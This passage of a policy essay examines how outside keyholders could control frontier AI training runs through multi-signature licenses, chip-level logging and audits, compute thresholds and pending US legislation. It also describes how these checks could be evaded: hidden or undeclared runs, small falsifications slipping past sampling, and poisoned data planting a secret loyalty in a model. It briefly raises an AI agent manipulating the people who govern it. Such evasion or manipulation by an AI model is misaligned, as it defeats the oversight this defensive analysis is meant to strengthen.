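Custodians could add a term to the compute rental contract requiring the provider to get three of their signatures before connecting a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. The AI company's leaders couldn't order the provider's engineers to ignore this rule.

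However, the provider might not notice a new run, because a frontier developer may rent an entire cluster for years and can start another run without asking for more chips. To catch this, the provider would have to track individual jobs, but designs like Amazon's Nitro deliberately prevent it from reading what customers do. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues' judgment that verifying a workload in detail was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although secure hardware was getting closer to making this possible.

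Providers also have their own interests. Microsoft, for example, offered Altman a job during his dispute with OpenAI's board. A provider that has invested in a developer, or hopes to rent it more chips, may not want to stop a training run that the chief executive calls urgent.

None of this applies to companies that own their data centers, such as Google. Custodians could inspect those sites, an approach Ansari also rates as deployable, but inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A company could also transfer its largest clusters to a separate body and rent them back, but that would help only if leadership couldn't replace the people who ran that body.

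### Records of what the chips trained

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that lets a training run start but makes it hard to hide afterward. Each chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the model weights it holds in memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Governments track chips from the factory onward so nobody can build up a secret stock. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to explain each snapshot. The developer produces the matching transcript, and the two sides check that the training it describes would have produced the logged weights.

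The inspector doesn't need to examine many chips to find a large run. If the run used a share *s* of the company's chips and the inspector samples *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one that took part is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

For a run on 3% of the chips, enough for OpenAI to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, a sample of 100 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that took part. For a run on 0.01% of the chips, that chance would be only 1%. Shavit accepts this limitation. The system doesn't cover small training runs, older chips without the necessary security features, or weights that someone copies after training.

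Two of Shavit's assumptions fit governments better than weight custodians. Inspectors would look for violations from the past few months, and a leader might finish a replacement model and use it before they found the violation. Shavit also assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, but a leader about to seize power might not care what an inspector discovered later.

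Shavit's outline left several technical problems open. Researchers have since tested related methods, mostly on small models. *SciCheck* (2026) tests whether a training run was done honestly by comparing it with a reference run and repeating sampled segments. For models with 300,000 weights, verification took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining, partly because the reference run is itself a full-length training run. Repeating the segments took only 0.38 seconds for a network that took 24.8 seconds to train. At the same ratios, verifying a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between $180 million and $480 million, though nobody knows whether the ratios hold for models more than a million times larger.

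Under *OVIG* (2026), auditors check only a sample of the intervals in a training run. Checking 5% or 10% of them was practical in the tests. Replaying the run exactly would have made verification 4.75 times as expensive and required more than 1,100 times as much storage and data transfer.

This kind of sampling is good at catching widespread cheating. If auditors check each interval with 5% probability and the developer has falsified 60 of them, they will find at least one about 95% of the time. If the developer has falsified only one, they will miss it 95% of the time, which is a serious weakness if a small amount of planted data can create a secret loyalty. The scheme also requires the developer to put down a deposit. The risk of losing it may deter a business, but would matter little to someone who expected to take control of the country.

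*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to check older chips that lack security hardware by having a secure enclave on another processor repeat a random sample of their work. Checking 15% of the work added 30.2% to the training time of RoBERTa-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The same overhead would stretch a 29-day run to 38 days. Training entirely inside the enclave was slower by a factor of 6.3 to 8.7. These tests used a single chip, far fewer than the many thousands in a frontier run.

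All three methods check a run that the developer has declared. To find an undeclared run, an inspector must also account for every other chip, and Dean and Larsen's possible error of 6% of a company's compute would be large enough to hide one. Custodians must also protect transcripts that contain checkpoints as securely as the finished weights.

### One run from request to custody

Suppose a company wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on 100,000 chips, which would take 29 days. The sequence shows how the mechanisms could fit together, although no company works this way and the chips in steps 3 and 4 don't exist yet.

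1. The head of the project submits the file that describes the run. Belfield suggests that developers also make a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, covering the abilities they expect, their security and their plans for testing.
2. A technical reviewer who works for the keyholders confirms that the code and data match their fingerprints, and searches the data for planted examples. Three of the five keyholders sign.
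3. The signatures create a license for the named chips. It allows 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and expires after 40 days. The extra tenth covers work that crashes will destroy.
4. The chips encrypt every checkpoint before it leaves them, with a key that needs three holders. After a crash the run resumes automatically from the latest checkpoint, provided that the code and limits are the same.
5. Inspectors sample chips and training intervals each week and compare them with the signed file.
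6. The run ends and the license lapses. The final weights leave the chips already encrypted, the keyholders record their fingerprint, and an auditor checks the operations counted against the number approved.

No unlocked copy of the weights ever exists outside the chips. The successor model is therefore under custody from its first checkpoint, which leaves no gap after training when someone could take an unlocked copy.

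Review is the hardest step to get right, because keyholders can faithfully enforce a file even if its data contains a secret loyalty. Engineers change settings during a run when something goes wrong. If they had to wait a day for three signatures, leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste about $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Keyholders could approve a range of settings in advance and let one on-call reviewer accept other changes, which the full group would examine later.

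### Where to set the threshold

Keyholders can't study every job, so they need a rule for which ones require signatures. Governments have mostly used total training compute to decide what to regulate. The EU's AI Act adds obligations for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill.

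Neither number would cover the cheapest ways to produce a replacement model. The first two figures in the table below assume 40% utilization, which is high for reinforcement learning.

| Training job | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, from an open-weight model | 10¹⁹ | No | No | No |
| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 | Up to 2 × 10²³ | No | No | Perhaps |
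| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even complete training runs can fall below the higher threshold, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did.

With a lower compute threshold, keyholders would also have to approve ordinary research runs. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research, at 40% utilization, it could complete about two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a week, three of 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 300 of 10²³ FLOP a day. These are upper limits, since no company spends all its research compute on runs of one size. But keyholders couldn't carefully review even 30 requests a day.

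*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer can gain ability without crossing a training threshold. The developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse one through methods such as distillation, enlarge one after its initial training, or spend more compute when the model answers. To illustrate the last, Ansari writes that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but are not sufficient on their own.

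Custodians have an advantage over regulators here because they already hold some of the materials used to train a replacement. They could require signatures for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and for smaller runs that start from a locked checkpoint or train on the locked model's stored answers. Nobody would have to measure these smaller runs, since staff couldn't start them without requesting the materials. Small runs that start from open-weight models would still not need signatures.

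Any fixed threshold will also go out of date, like those in the compute clause between Microsoft and OpenAI. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a FLOP threshold to measures such as memory speed because it is simpler and more consistent, but they want experts to revise it regularly. They suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The maximum number of requests would rise ninefold over those two years, even if the company bought no more chips.

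### Telling training from serving

Custodians have to exempt serving from the approval rule, so they need to know that chips assigned to serving aren't being used for training. They can't verify this with a license that only counts operations, because a leader could use an allowance meant for serving customers on a training run.

Ansari's April taxonomy describes classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and chip activity to recognize AI training. In a cooperative cloud setting, the classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That is promising, but they were distinguishing training from other computing in general, not specifically from serving models. Nobody had systematically tested them against customers who were trying to fool them. At 95% accuracy, they would also misclassify 500 of every 10,000 jobs.

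The boundary between training and inference is blurred, because a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning with the same computation it uses to answer customers. The teacher model in distillation also runs only inference.

Checking the weights might be easier than interpreting the activity, because a model's weights change during training but not during serving. Under a system like Shavit's, a snapshot from a serving chip should match the fingerprint of an approved model, and the company would have to explain any snapshot that didn't. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning hold weights that change periodically, so the company would have to declare those chips as part of a training run.

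This check would also give custodians another chance to detect a replacement model that leaders had trained in secret. The leaders would eventually want to run the model, and its weights would match nothing on the approved list. Custodians could detect this only if the model ran on chips they could inspect.

### Chips outside the main data centers

Most of these mechanisms are easier to apply to a few large clusters than to scattered hardware. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled whether a developer could train a large model on hardware spread over many sites. Rahman concluded that this has become feasible, though inefficient, so regulators who watch only the largest data centers may miss a large run. To counter this, Rahman recommended chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as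 well as its speed.

The problem is smaller for custodians of a single company, because most of its chips appear in its accounts. The custodians would still need to see purchases and rental contracts, including those of its subsidiaries. An auditor with access to the company's payments may be more useful for this than any device built into a chip.

### What the bills and the accord would reach

A law could give custodians, or a public agency, authority that a chief executive can't withdraw. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that US and EU rules in 2025 focused mainly on models offered to outsiders, and that their unclear scope could let systems used inside a company escape oversight. A replacement model that leaders kept for themselves would be such a system.

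*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Training | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Regulators could limit inputs or the growth of abilities | Government evaluators would test models first | The government could block it |
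| MONITOR Act | Outside the approval requirement | Outside the approval requirement | Needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Reporting duties, but no binding federal safety standards | Covered in the July definition of catastrophic risk | The government could block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to shared control of training. It would let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to a frontier model. Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably cap it. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would make it harder for a leader to replace reluctant engineers with loyal AI systems.

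The MONITOR Act requires approval before a model is released, but a leader who kept a model private would never request it. Earlier, in September, the bill's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, called for a law requiring truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). That law would be more useful for custody because monitors could learn of a training run long before anyone applied to release the model.

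The FRONTIER Act mainly makes companies more transparent. The July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. The forum post describes duties that grow with a company's size. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, roughly five companies, would have to retain an outside organization for ongoing assessment. Assessors could ask about internal training, but this is a much weaker check than holding a key needed to authorize it.

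Congress has passed none of these. If it passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will take effect sooner but is voluntary. Frontier developers have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Depending on what those standards require, the accord could cover training and internal use. For custody, it matters whether auditors can see records of every large job. It also matters whether they report to anyone outside the company, since an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss is in a weak position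 to expose that executive.

### Costs, secrets and new power

Companies will object to the expense, and the measured overheads lend some support to that objection. A frontier developer may still accept them, since OpenAI already pays for expensive monitoring that no outside body requires. Signatures add almost no expense, and sampling can keep the checks affordable, but a full reference run for every model would be hard to justify.

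Trade secrets are a harder problem. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing its secrets. Belfield suggests that data center inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring. Shavit would have inspectors work with fingerprints of the transcripts rather than their contents. With these precautions, inspectors can still verify how much compute a run used. But companies would need to let at least a few trusted outsiders read the data to search for a secret loyalty.

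Approvals would also slow research, probably more than early proposals assumed. Belfield expected little burden because only a few companies could do frontier runs, and each would do so only once or twice a year. But Anthropic's latest internal models came only a month or two apart. Custodians could avoid most of the delay by approving budgets for groups of similar experiments and individually reviewing only the largest runs, though they would then know less about each experiment.

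The most serious objection is that whoever controls the licenses could coerce a company by threatening to stop its chips. A government with this power could use it against a company it disliked, or to demand a private model for itself. Ansari calls the equivalent power between countries a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would reject. Researchers have proposed sharing the power among several countries but haven't designed the arrangement in detail.

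Within one company, custodians could reduce the danger by restricting what a signature can do. Keyholders might be able to refuse a new training run, but not to order one or to shut down services that customers already use. No organization, including the government, should hold enough key shares to decide alone. A refusal could still put a company months behind its rivals, so the company would need a fast appeal to people as independent of its leadership as the keyholders.

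### What small tests and equations can establish

Researchers can prove that an approval rule has a particular property if their assumptions hold. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) analyzes a rule that people use to decide jointly whether a deployed AI agent gets a license for more compute. For each side, the rule adds the square roots of everyone's contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units scores 36. The agent gets its license even though the supporters contributed only 20 units in total.

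Chandra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the decision depends on how broad and strong the support is, not on wealth. The proof assumes that the contributors are distinct, verified people. The model excludes catastrophic harm and leaves open whether the AI agent could manipulate the people who govern it. Keyholders who relied on the company's own models to review training requests would face the same risk of manipulation.

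Prototypes can show whether a chip refuses to work without a signature and how much time the check adds. Most tests so far have used models far smaller than frontier models, and they provide little evidence about whether the controls would stop a determined owner. Ansari's September study of controls on models in use found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 mechanisms, but that these were ready only if the company running the model cooperated.

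No prototype can show whether three keyholders would refuse a chief executive who told them a rival was weeks ahead. A company could learn something about this without waiting for new chips by making its scheduling software require outside signatures for one medium-sized training run. It could then record how long approval took, how often staff asked for exceptions, and whether the signers ever refused.
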